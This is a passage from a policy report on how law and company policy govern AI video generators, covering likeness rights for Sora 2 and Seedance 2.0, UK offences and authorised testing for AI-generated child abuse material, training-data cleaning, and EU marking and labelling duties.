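States were still acting on their own authority in late 2026. In November, Virginia and Oregon brought consumer-protection suits over Grok. xAI would have had every reason to plead a federal pre-emption statute in its July suit if one had existed, but its recorded claims rest on free speech alone. AI Challenge Watch, which also follows the Justice Department's task force, classes that suit as a private challenge. A state can therefore still try to penalise a developer for what its customers make, if the state's law survives the First Amendment and Section 230. The Eighth Circuit has yet to explain its view of the First Amendment question.

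## Sora 2 and the rules on a person's likeness

Laws on intimate images do not cover a clip of a dead comedian telling new jokes, or of a living actor in a film he never made. The company that hosts a model may be the first to set a rule on such clips. OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with an app where users made ten-second videos with sound and shared them in a feed. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), an article on a law journal's website, reports that the app was downloaded one million times in less than five days.

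### Consent for the living, objections for the dead

Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) describes a feature called a cameo. Users proved their identity by following a series of instructions, and could then appear in videos and let friends use their likeness. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised that people could withdraw this permission at any time, and could see and delete every video that included them, including other users' drafts. The app refused uploaded photographs of people, and OpenAI said it took measures to block depictions of public figures who had not enrolled.

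In Sora 2, the person depicted gave consent after an identity check, which is much better evidence of consent than the checkbox on a nudifier site. But people who had not enrolled depended on OpenAI's filters and on how the company treated public figures.

From launch, Sora 2's likeness rules left a gap for dead public figures. Within three weeks, realistic clips of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and acting out racial stereotypes had spread across social media, according to Michigan Public (2025). The families of the comedians Robin Williams and George Carlin also objected to Sora videos. On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company was blocking videos of him. CP24's *OpenAI's Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained* (2025) quotes OpenAI's view that there are "strong free speech interests"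 in depicting historical figures, but that families should ultimately have control. OpenAI also began letting estates ask for a person to be excluded from Sora videos.

Living people thus had to opt in to the use of their likeness, while the representatives of dead people had to opt out. The difference has some justification, because nobody can give permission for a clip of Napoleon. But the opt-out rule favours families with an organised estate, who are more likely to notice the clips and have clear authority to object.

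OpenAI's policy required a living person's permission to generate their likeness, but its filters failed to stop users generating the actor Bryan Cranston during the invitation-only launch. He took the matter to the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* recounts. On 20 October the union, Cranston, OpenAI and the main talent agencies issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its safeguards and promised to respond quickly to complaints. The statement, which Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reproduces, contains no figures on how often the filters failed before or after the change.

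OpenAI also made concessions to the owners of fictional characters. In *Sora update #1*, an October 2025 blog post, its chief executive Sam Altman promised them detailed control over the use of their characters, similar to the opt-in rule for faces, and said the company would try sharing revenue with them.

### A looser rule, then no app

On 23 March 2026 OpenAI relaxed its ban on photographs of people. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could now turn pictures of family and friends into video if they attested that everyone shown had agreed. OpenAI limited these videos more strictly than cameos, which it had renamed characters, and limited pictures of children more strictly still. It could make this change without outside approval because the original ban was its own product policy.

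The next day OpenAI announced that it was ending Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives closing dates of 26 April for the app and website and 24 September for the API. The reasons were commercial. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a great deal of scarce computing power and that OpenAI wanted to focus on fewer products. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) recalls the alarm that the app had caused in Hollywood, but OpenAI did not give this as a reason. Disney had even licensed its characters for Sora as part of a $1 billion deal. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI was winding down that deal.

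Field also reports that civil society groups criticized the closure, saying it left people harmed by Sora videos without redress. A cameo's owner could delete clips inside the app, but not the copies that other users had already posted elsewhere.

### Seedance 2.0

ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, launched its hosted video model Seedance 2.0 in China on 12 February 2026. Users quickly shared clips of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI "clip art"* (2026). Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter the next day, and Paramount followed a day later. SAG-AFTRA condemned the unauthorised use of its members' voices and likenesses. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company (Axios,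 *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*, 2026).

By 16 February ByteDance had promised stronger safeguards against copying characters and celebrities. In a separate complaint from China, a well-known video creator showed that the model could reproduce his voice and appearance without his consent. Accounts of what ByteDance then withdrew come mainly from businesses that sell video tools. Cliprise reports that ByteDance disabled the generation of real people from photographs and suspended a feature that produced a voice from a face. Mango Animate's *Seedance 2.0 in Trouble* describes the restriction on photographs and video of real people as applying to the Chinese version.

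The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 is so good at copying Disney characters* warned that enforcing copyright against a Chinese company might be nearly impossible. But ByteDance suspended the model's global launch in March, according to a report by The Information summarised in AI Scroll's *Hollywood Halts an AI Video Revolution*. The studios presumably had some power over ByteDance because it wanted customers abroad. The suspension probably only delayed the launch, since Seedance 2.0 appeared in an international ranking by mid-2026.

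### The "primarily designed" test

Neither company changed its product because a court had found the model unlawful. Two American measures would let people sue the supplier of a tool that copies their likeness, but under both, liability depends on the tool's purpose.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, gives everyone a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness (Tennessee General Assembly, *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024*, 2024). The Act lets a person sue anyone who publishes their voice or likeness knowing that they did not authorise it. They can also sue the supplier of a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce the photograph, voice or likeness of "a particular, identifiable individual", if the supplier knows that the person has not agreed.

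The proposed federal NO FAKES Act would create a similar right across the United States. The amended text of the US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) covers a product or service if any one of these conditions holds:

- Its maker primarily designed it to produce unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals".
- It has only limited commercial value apart from producing such replicas.
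- The supplier, or someone working with the supplier to the supplier's knowledge, markets it for that purpose.

Congress used the same three-part structure in 1998 for devices that break digital locks. For replicas, a supplier is liable only if it also knows that its product meets the test, or deliberately avoids finding out. Under a safe harbour, a supplier whose product does not meet the test is not liable merely because customers use the product to make and publish replicas.

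| Product | ELVIS Act | NO FAKES Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|
| General video model, such as Sora 2 | Probably outside: it has many purposes | Outside, unless someone markets it for copying named people |
| Face-swap app where users supply any face | Unclear | Probably outside |
| Face-swap app with a menu of celebrities who have not agreed | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Model fine-tuned on one person without consent | Covered if the supplier knows | Covered if the supplier knows |

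A general model falls outside a purpose test because it has ordinary commercial uses, such as making landscapes, cartoons and advertisements. This holds however many replicas its users produce and however cheaply the developer could have blocked them. That cost would count under the design defect test that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues propose, as it does under the safeguards condition in the EU's nudification ban. A purpose test gives developers more certainty and protects general tools, but it gives OpenAI no legal reason to improve a filter that lets through replicas of Bryan Cranston. OpenAI supports the NO FAKES Act, which would require little of it as a model developer.

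The bill would require more of OpenAI as the operator of a feed. If Sora's app were still running, it would probably qualify as an online service. It would then have to remove an unauthorised replica after a valid notice, and then any matching copies that users upload later. The bill's text classes it as an intellectual property law, so Section 230 would not protect the service from claims under the bill.

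Whether Tennessee's law covers the face-swap app depends on how a court reads "a particular, identifiable individual". The app exists to produce likenesses, but the customer chooses whose. A court could decide that each uploaded face fits the phrase, or that the law covers only tools built around a known person. The law firm WSGR noted that the meaning of "primary purpose or function" was also still open. The federal wording is harder for a plaintiff to satisfy, since an app that accepts any face has no specifically identified target. *NO FAKES Act section by section* (2024), which summarises an earlier version, describes a tool designed to produce "one or more unauthorized digital replicas" and does not mention identified people, so the present text is probably narrower. Many customers swap their own faces or those of friends who agreed, which helps the app under either version.

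A fine-tuned model of one person, the kind that Civitai banned, is the clearest target, because the person who uploads it can hardly deny what it is for. But the financial penalty would be modest. If a hobbyist uploaded a model of an actress, and 2,000 people downloaded it and each posted one clip, the hobbyist would owe her $5,000 for the model, or her actual losses plus his profits if these were greater. Each person who posted a clip would also owe her at least $5,000. That adds up to at least $10 million, but she would have to find all 2,000 people to collect it. The developer of the base model would owe nothing.

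Image-to-video models also make this target less important, since they can do the same work and, as general models, fall outside the test.

### Status of the two American measures

The ELVIS Act has had little effect on AI tools in court. IP Law Group's *From Graceland to Capitol Hill* found no judicial opinions under it in its first year. Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola under the Act in November 2025, but the complaint concerned an advertisement with a human tribute singer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025).

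The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act by voice vote in June 2026, although some senators feared that it would discourage lawful speech, as Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reported. The bill exempts news, biography, satire and parody, unless the replica shows sexually explicit conduct. It went on the Senate calendar on 24 June, and BillTrack50 (2026) had recorded no further step by August. Like the DEFIANCE Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

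If the bill passes, the estates of people who died long ago could also claim protection. An estate would have to register within 90 days after the law took effect and show authorised public use of the person's likeness during the two years before enactment. Protection would end no later than 70 years after death, which is 2038 for Martin Luther King Jr. A registered estate could still lose a case over a clip that a court considered satire.

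The bill would also displace state claims over replicas in expressive works, except claims that existed on 2 January 2025, including Tennessee's, and those under state laws on sexual or election replicas. A state therefore probably could not later extend liability for ordinary likenesses to general video models.

### Denmark's right against sharing

The Danish government's draft amendment to the Copyright Act would regulate the sharing of imitations, not the tools used to make them. It would require a person's consent before anyone makes a realistic digital imitation of them available to the public, and it would cover private people as well as performers. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, explains that protection would last for 50 years after death and that caricature, satire, parody and pastiche would in principle remain lawful.

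The Danish draft relies on the Digital Services Act for enforcement. The Act requires platforms to deal with notices of illegal content, and national law can define what is illegal. Once Denmark forbids unauthorised imitations, a woman who finds a fake video of herself can notify the platform. The Danish Ministry of Culture noted in its 2025 plan that regulators can fine a platform that fails to meet its duties, for example by ignoring a notice.

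She would not need to know which model produced the clip, or prove what anyone designed it for, so the right works equally well against clips from hosted and open-weight models. But the right, like the removal duty in the Take It Down Act, helps only once someone has found the video and reported it. The Ministry acknowledged that the law would apply only in Denmark, so a platform could remove a video there and still show it elsewhere.

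The copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz considers copyright the wrong framework for protecting a person's likeness. The Danish parliament, the Folketinget (2025), recorded a question asking the culture minister to answer his criticism and explain the apparent paradox of using copyright, which traditionally encourages people to share and license creative work, to stop sharing. The same concern applies to the NO FAKES Act, an American bill that would create a right people can license. A performer under pressure might sign it away, though the bill limits this by capping licences from living people at ten years and requiring a description of the intended uses.

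Under the Danish draft, the rules would take effect on 1 July 2026. A month before that date, the European Commission's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) still described them as a draft. The Commission had sent comments on the draft in February.

### Why the companies changed their rules

Most of the changes to Sora came from publicity and organised bargaining. OpenAI blocked depictions of King after offensive clips spread widely and his estate complained, and it strengthened its filters after Cranston's union and the talent agencies became involved. The NO FAKES Act was only a bill, and the commitments in the joint statement were voluntary. Existing law may have strengthened the performers' position, since California passed a law in 2024 requiring consent for the use of their digital replicas (MPR News, 2025).

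Copyright probably had more influence on the companies than likeness law. American studios can sue under federal copyright law and have the money to do so. OpenAI promised the owners of characters something close to an opt-in, but it left the families of dead people, whose rights vary by state, to ask for exclusion. The studios sent letters about Seedance two or three days before ByteDance promised safeguards. ByteDance also reportedly withdrew the face-to-voice feature after a complaint from one creator with an audience, so publicity may also be effective without pressure from the studios' lawyers.

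People with no estate, union or audience had none of these advantages. On Sora, their main protection was the ban on uploading photographs of people, which OpenAI adopted and later relaxed without a public dispute.

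## Child sexual abuse material: the United Kingdom's offences and testing rules

Consent decides most disputes over likenesses and adult intimate images, but it has no part in the law on CSAM because a child cannot give it. In the United Kingdom it is a crime to make or possess CSAM, whether it comes from a camera or a model, and in 2026 Parliament extended the criminal law to the tools that produce it.

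### How much the Internet Watch Foundation found

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, searches for CSAM online and works to get it taken down. Its analysts found 13 photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, a rise of 26,362 per cent, according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026). A slightly later count, in IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, put the 2025 total at 3,443. The percentage is so large mainly because the 2024 count was so small.

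AI videos made up about 5 per cent of the 63,682 criminal videos that the IWF assessed in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the AI videos were in Category A, the most severe class in UK law, compared with 43 per cent of the other videos.

Other counts give very different rates of growth.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI videos found by the IWF | 13 in 2024 | 3,443 in 2025 | About 265-fold |
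| AI images and videos together | About 7,000 in 2024 (calculated) | 8,029 in 2025 | Up 14% |
| Reports to the IWF that contained AI material | 193 in 2024 | 491 in 2025 | Up 154% |
| AI still images found by the IWF | 4,512 in all of 2025 | 6,310 in the first half of 2026 | Up 40% in half the time |
| AI-linked reports to the US CyberTipline | 4,700 in 2023 | More than 400,000 in 2025 | At least 85-fold |

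The 8,029 figure comes from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*. If videos rose from 13 to more than 3,000 while the total rose by only 14 per cent, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. Offenders probably did not make fewer images in 2025. The total can swing when analysts find one large collection in one year and none in the next. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports, and one report can cover a single picture or hundreds. The Japan Times reported that in the first half of 2025 the IWF recorded 1,286 AI videos and found AI material on 210 webpages, so a few new pages could change the total noticeably.

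A count of discovered material is best treated as a minimum because it leaves out whatever people make and keep on their own computers. It also grows when analysts search harder or in new places. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, cites an IWF finding of 3,512 AI images on one dark-web forum in one month. That number is equal to more than three-quarters of the IWF's count of AI still images for all of 2025.

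Analysts also have to identify which material is AI-generated. They used to look for an overly polished appearance, but IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that this sign was no longer reliable in 2025, so some AI images may now pass as photographs.

The newest figures, from October 2026, cover only still images (InternetUA, *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році*, 2026), so they cannot show whether video kept growing at the same pace. Girls appeared in 98 per cent of the images for which the IWF recorded age and gender (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026).

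The American figures need even more caution. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) explains that the CyberTipline, the national channel for reports of child exploitation, counts tips rather than victims or images, and that many tips do not establish what part AI played. In the first half of 2026, a British removal service received 420 reports from children who believed that someone had faked a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

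These totals show that photorealistic abuse videos have gone from rare to common and that their content is unusually severe. They do not show which models people used, so we cannot tell from them how much a developer's choices contributed.

### The offence aimed at tools

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating CSAM or in making its creation easier. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Parallel sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland.

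The British offence defines a "thing" to include a program, information in electronic form and a service. An app built to produce abuse images is plainly covered. Most laws have more difficulty covering a fine-tuned model, because it is only a file of numbers until other software loads it, and the EU's ban on systems that generate CSAM may miss it for that reason. Under the British offence, the file counts as information in electronic form, and fine-tuning is a way of adapting it. Because the offence also refers to making abuse images easier to create, it should also cover the small add-on files that work only with a base model.

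Because possession is enough, a person can commit the offence by downloading such a file, even if they never share it. The EU ban leaves such possession to national criminal law. The person has a defence if they can prove that they did not know what the file was and had no cause to suspect it, or that somebody sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

The offence probably does not cover the developer of a general video model. Someone must have made or adapted the tool *for use* in creating CSAM, and a model built for advertisements and short films does not fit that description, even if its developer filtered the training data badly. A model that a hobbyist has fine-tuned on adult pornography is a harder case. It may be able to depict children, but a prosecutor would still have to show a connection to creating CSAM, and section 72 does not specify how a court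 should treat a model with several uses.

A model-sharing site that stores a user's upload commits no offence if it did not know that the file was a CSAM generator and removes it promptly once it does know. This gives the site a strong reason to act on a warning from the police or the IWF, but no reason to look for such files itself. Australia's standard, by contrast, requires sharing sites to set and enforce terms for uploaders.

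Section 77 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* sets a maximum sentence of ten years in prison for running, maintaining or moderating an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual exploitation. Section 75 widens an existing offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to include advice on creating abuse images. If a company commits the tool offence, a director who agreed to it or knowingly tolerated it is also guilty. The tool offence applies to British nationals and companies abroad, but not to a foreign uploader with no connection to the United Kingdom.

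Most of this was not in force by the summer. Provisions of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* generally take effect on a day that a minister appoints, and in late August the official text still marked section 72 as not in force. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act* describes the regulations that took effect on 29 June as a first tranche. In October, InternetUA, summarising The Guardian, described adapting or distributing such models as already illegal. Ministers may have brought the offence into force in the autumn, or the reports may have assumed that it took effect when the law was passed.

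### A separate offence for nudification tools

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, on tools for making fake intimate images, took effect on 29 June 2026. The two offences are similar but differ where an adult's consent could matter.

| | CSAM generators (section 72) | Nudification tools (section 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying, offering to supply | Making, adapting, supplying, offering to supply |
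| How a court identifies the tool | Someone made or adapted it for creating CSAM | A reasonable person would think, in all the circumstances, that it was for creating fake intimate images |
| Defence based on safeguards | None | The defendant took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |
| Status | Not in force in late August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

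Section 99 does not punish possession of a tool that makes nude images of adults, because an adult may want to make such images of herself. Making or requesting such an image of another adult without consent is a different offence, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought into force in February.

Section 99's reasonable person test makes it difficult for a nudifier to rely on its terms of service, since a court can look at its advertising, its menu and its customers. A general video service would probably pass that test. If it did not, it would have to prove that it had taken *all* reasonable steps. In practice, both this standard and the EU's requirement of reasonable and adequate safeguards depend on what courts come to regard as reasonable, though the UK wording sounds stricter. Minnesota's text, by contrast, gives no credit for safeguards.

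A developer of open weights is again in an uncertain position. It could argue that it supplied a general model rather than a generator of intimate images. If that argument failed, it would have to show which precautions were reasonable before release, because it can take few afterwards.

### Why testing a model can be a crime

The obvious way to test whether a model can produce CSAM is to prompt it to do so, but a developer who does this creates an illegal image if the model generates one. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that because the law prohibited making or possessing this material in all contexts, most companies had to rely on indirect and imperfect tests. Creţu and colleagues tested data filtering with a harmless substitute for the same reason. IWF (2025) noted that a tester could commit an offence by inadvertently producing criminal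 imagery.

A few careful attempts cannot show that a model rarely produces illegal images. To be 95 per cent confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If the true failure rate were exactly one in 1,000, those attempts would produce about three illegal images on average. A test able to detect such a failure rate therefore has to allow for some criminal output.

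Testers can avoid committing an offence by using substitute tests, but they must then guess how the model would respond to a real attempt to generate abuse material. A model that refuses to undress an adult may behave differently with a child, and a filter may recognise words in a test prompt that an offender would avoid.

### The UK's authorised testers

In November 2025 the British government proposed giving ministers powers to designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as authorised testers (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*). In the House of Lords, the argument for the change was that a company with a legal defence could learn what its model was capable of and design out the harmful results (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

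Under sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a minister may make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they investigate whether a technology was built to create prohibited material, or test whether it could be used to do so. The regulations can attach conditions to each authorisation, allow the minister to suspend or withdraw it, charge fees, and make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

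The scheme covers more than CSAM. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, explained in a letter, *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower*, that new clauses would replace a power in the bill that covered only CSAM testing with one that also covers extreme pornography and intimate images. Testers can also have a defence to the new tool offence. This matters for open-weight models because the most informative test is to fine-tune the model as an abuser would and see what it produces, which requires making something that section 72 forbids.

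The power to make these regulations began on 29 June 2026, but it does not itself authorise anyone. According to the UK Government's *Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, the regulations need the approval of both Houses of Parliament. AISI and the Home Office planned to consult companies, child safety organisations, police and academics on the conditions, including how to prevent leaks of material and protect the researchers who must look at it.

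The scheme will let developers test their models lawfully but does not require them to, so a careless developer can carry on as before. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to go further. The government could answer that authorised charities will not need a developer's cooperation to test an open-weight model, since anyone can download it. A charity could then warn sharing sites about a model that performs badly, but the storage rule requires a site to remove a file only if it is a CSAM generator, and a general model that performs badly in testing is not one.

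AISI accepts that checks on a base model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of models that people run on their own computers.

### Testing in the European Union and the United States

The EU's CSAM prohibition makes an exception for lawful testing only where national law already provides a "without right" defence. A tester who generates an abuse image may therefore still commit a crime under the law of the country where the test takes place.

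The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse lets member states decide how far such defences extend. Its preamble mentions medical, scientific and similar purposes, as well as the work of police and prosecutors. A company with laboratories in several countries would therefore need advice on each country's criminal law, since the same test could be lawful in one and a serious offence in another. A British-style authorisation would be clearer, but testers would depend on a minister's approval.

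US federal law contains no general exemption for testing AI models. Knowingly producing or possessing CSAM is a crime, and the definition includes computer-generated images that look like real photographs of children or show an identifiable child. A person charged with possession has a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. That defence protects someone who comes across an image by accident. It would not cover the 3,000-attempt test described above, because the test could be expected to produce three images and the tester would have set out to produce them.

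The proposed PROACTIV AI Data Act, which Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in 2025, would have a federal standards body write voluntary practices for finding CSAM in training datasets, and would limit the liability of developers who follow them. Without such a limit, companies have a reason not to search their data, because they may discover that they have been holding illegal images. The bill would not help people who want to find out what a finished model can produce.

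### LAION-5B and the cleaning of training data

LAION-5B, the dataset behind early versions of Stable Diffusion, was a list of more than five billion web addresses with captions, and developers downloaded the images themselves. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected of leading to CSAM. He took entries that an automated classifier rated as probably sexual and compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material, so that nobody on his team had to open them. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped to confirm matches, and outside checks had validated 1,008 when the report appeared.

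LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the list, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in August 2024. It removed 2,236 links, about one in every 2.5 million, that matched lists from the IWF, the Canadian centre and others.

Removing the links was right whatever its effect on later models, because each one led to a picture of a real child's abuse, and every developer who downloaded the dataset copied the picture. It probably had little effect on what models can generate, since a model may not need CSAM in its training data to produce it. Matching against lists also finds only images that somebody has already identified.

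Few laws require developers to make even this basic check. Australia's standard requires generative services in its high-impact category to detect abuse material in training data, and the EU ban mentions data cleaning as one possible safeguard. The UK's tool offence contains no such duty. A developer who knowingly keeps CSAM is already committing a crime, but a law against knowing possession gives developers little reason to look for it in their data.

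### The Safety by Design commitments

Voluntary promises cover part of the gap. In April 2024 Thorn, an American child safety organisation, and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit group, announced commitments called Safety by Design. The first companies to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. They promised to find and remove CSAM from training data, to release models only after evaluating them for child safety, and to keep abusive models and images off their services.

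There is little evidence on whether they kept these promises. Thorn published progress reports on a few of the smaller signatories, including Civitai and Metaphysic, but these relied on information the companies supplied. Kamachee and colleagues' review of open video models offers an outside check on one signatory, Stability AI. The company released Stable Virtual Camera in 2025, after it had signed, and the model's published documents mention neither filtering of sexual training data nor tests for sexual content, though its licence prohibits abuse. Stability AI may have taken measures that it did not describe, but outsiders cannot check this, which makes its commitment much less useful to them.

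Alibaba, Tencent and Lightricks, which published the weights of several of the most widely used open video models, were not among the original ten signatories. Neither was xAI, whose chatbot later produced the sexualised images of apparent children that researchers found on X.

Part of the difficulty is technical. AISI and Thorn have since published a joint safety protocol for developers and model-hosting sites. It lists the reliable detection of CSAM, in training data and in outputs, as an unsolved problem, so a company can promise in good faith to remove all such material and still fail. The pledge to evaluate models also runs into the legal problem, since a company in Britain that tested its model directly would have broken the law.

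### Why child safety reaches the model layer

CSAM is regulated more strictly than other generated video partly because the main objections to regulating a tool don't apply to it. Only a few authorised people have a lawful reason to produce it, and a viewer can judge a clip without knowing about satire, context or consent. The law can therefore punish possession of a CSAM generator, as section 72 does, without endangering any use it would want to protect. Section 99 has no possession offence and includes a defence because the conduct it covers can involve consenting adults.

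That reasoning holds for a tool dedicated to abuse, but it is much weaker for a general video model, which may be able to produce CSAM because it can depict children, naked adults and realistic movement, all of which have lawful uses. Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, argues in InternetUA's report that technology companies have a duty to build tools that nobody could use for such abuse. This target is demanding but makes sense for a hosted service, whose operator can check requests and results. For open weights, taking it literally would mean not releasing any model that can depict both children and nudity. Creţu and colleagues' results suggest that filtering out children would harm some lawful uses and would not be a lasting safeguard.

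A developer could instead exclude all pornography from the training data and keep footage of children, which would affect most film-makers little. This looks like the more practical precaution for a video model, although it would hinder some lawful adult work and fine-tuning could reverse it. No British or EU law clearly requires this of a developer that releases only weights.

The claim that a ban restricts nothing lawful is weaker in the United States than in Britain. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images made without any real child, because the government could not show the direct harm that justifies banning photographs of abuse. Prosecutors can still use obscenity law, and the definition of CSAM covers images of identifiable children, but in 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI images in his own home. An American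 version of section 72 would face a constitutional challenge that the British offence does not, at least for tools that generate images of children who do not exist.

Synthetic images can harm the children they depict and also take up police time. The IWF finds that many AI videos show real, recognisable victims, so a model can be used to extend a child's abuse years after it took place. AISI adds that police must search growing volumes of material for images of children who are in danger now. Realistic clips of invented children also take up that time.

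## The European Union's marking and labelling duties

A fabricated speech or news report does most of its harm to people who believe it is real, and the EU's AI Act tries to reduce that harm through disclosure. Article 50 requires companies that provide generative systems to mark what those systems produce, and professionals who publish deepfakes to label them. A developer that releases only a model has neither duty. Disclosure does not affect the status of CSAM, which is illegal whether or not viewers know how it was made.

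### What providers and deployers must do

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated or altered images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable format and to make the content detectable as artificial. Under the European Commission's guidelines, these are separate requirements, so a provider that puts a hidden watermark in every clip but gives nobody a way to detect it is in breach. The marking and detection must also be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible.

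Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose clearly that a deepfake is artificial, no later than when someone first sees it. A sentence in the terms of use is not enough, and neither is the provider's hidden mark, because viewers do not notice it. If people are likely to join a video partway through, the deployer should repeat the notice after the start.

The Act's definition of a deepfake refers to "existing" people, places and events, but the Commission interprets this to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic newsreader who never lived can therefore be a deepfake, while a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower cannot. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. In a feature film, a digital replica of a dead actor or a performer made to look younger will probably count, but a generated prairie behind a real actor will not.

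The duty is lighter for works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. Their makers must still disclose the deepfake, but in a way that does not spoil the work. If a clip both informs and entertains, the ordinary rule applies. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes in *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) that most of the advertising examples in the guidelines do not qualify for the lighter duty.

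Hidden marks help platforms, journalists and regulators who check a file, while labels help ordinary viewers. Neither makes unlawful content lawful. They also do little for the victim of an intimate deepfake, who is humiliated even if viewers know that the video is fake.

### Exceptions, fines and dates

Providers do not have to mark the results of standard editing or of changes that do not substantially alter the original. The Commission's examples include reducing noise, stabilising a shaky clip and colouring black-and-white footage. Swapping a face, changing the shape of someone's body and removing a person in a way that alters the meaning all require a mark. The law also exempts systems that it authorises for investigating crime. In film production, only the finished result needs a mark.

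The largest exception to the labelling duty is for private individuals. The Commission gives the example of a family that puts deepfakes on a Christmas card. The provider of the system must mark the pictures, but the family does not have to label them. Many deepfakes on social media will therefore carry at most a hidden mark, unless a platform adds a label.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. An app operator with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €60,000, less than half the maximum it would face under the nudification ban. The AI Office and national authorities divide supervision much as they do for that ban.

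Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that also introduced the nudification ban, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. According to its preamble, they needed time to adapt without disrupting the market. Until then, a professional had to label a deepfake even if the service that made it did not yet have to mark it.

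Nobody has to mark or label video generated before 2 August, and clips that older systems made during the four-month transition presumably do not need marks once it ends. A large amount of unmarked synthetic video will therefore stay in circulation lawfully, and platforms and viewers cannot treat a missing mark as evidence that a video is real.

Guidance on how to comply arrived late. The Code of Practice appeared on 10 June, and the European Commission approved its guidelines on 20 July, thirteen days before the duties began. According to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By 5 November, the page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered 23 language versions. The guidelines do not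 bind courts, but regulators will probably use them in the first cases.

### An app built on someone else's open-weight model

Suppose a small company downloads the weights of an open video model, runs it on rented servers and sells a video app under its own name. The company is then the provider of an AI system, so it must mark every clip and make a detector available. If the model's developer built in a watermark, the company may rely on it, but must be able to show a regulator that the watermark meets the legal standard. If the company fine-tunes the model, it needs to check that the watermark still works. If the model has no watermark, the company must add one or buy the technology from a specialist.

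Article 50 places no duties on the original model developer. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) describes model developers as "not directly bound" by the marking duty, although they may voluntarily sign the Code's section for providers. This is an odd result under the least-cost-avoider principle, because a developer could build in a watermark once for every app that uses its model, while the law makes each app operator arrange marking separately.

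Changing the facts changes who is responsible.

| Situation | Who must mark the clip | Who must label a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
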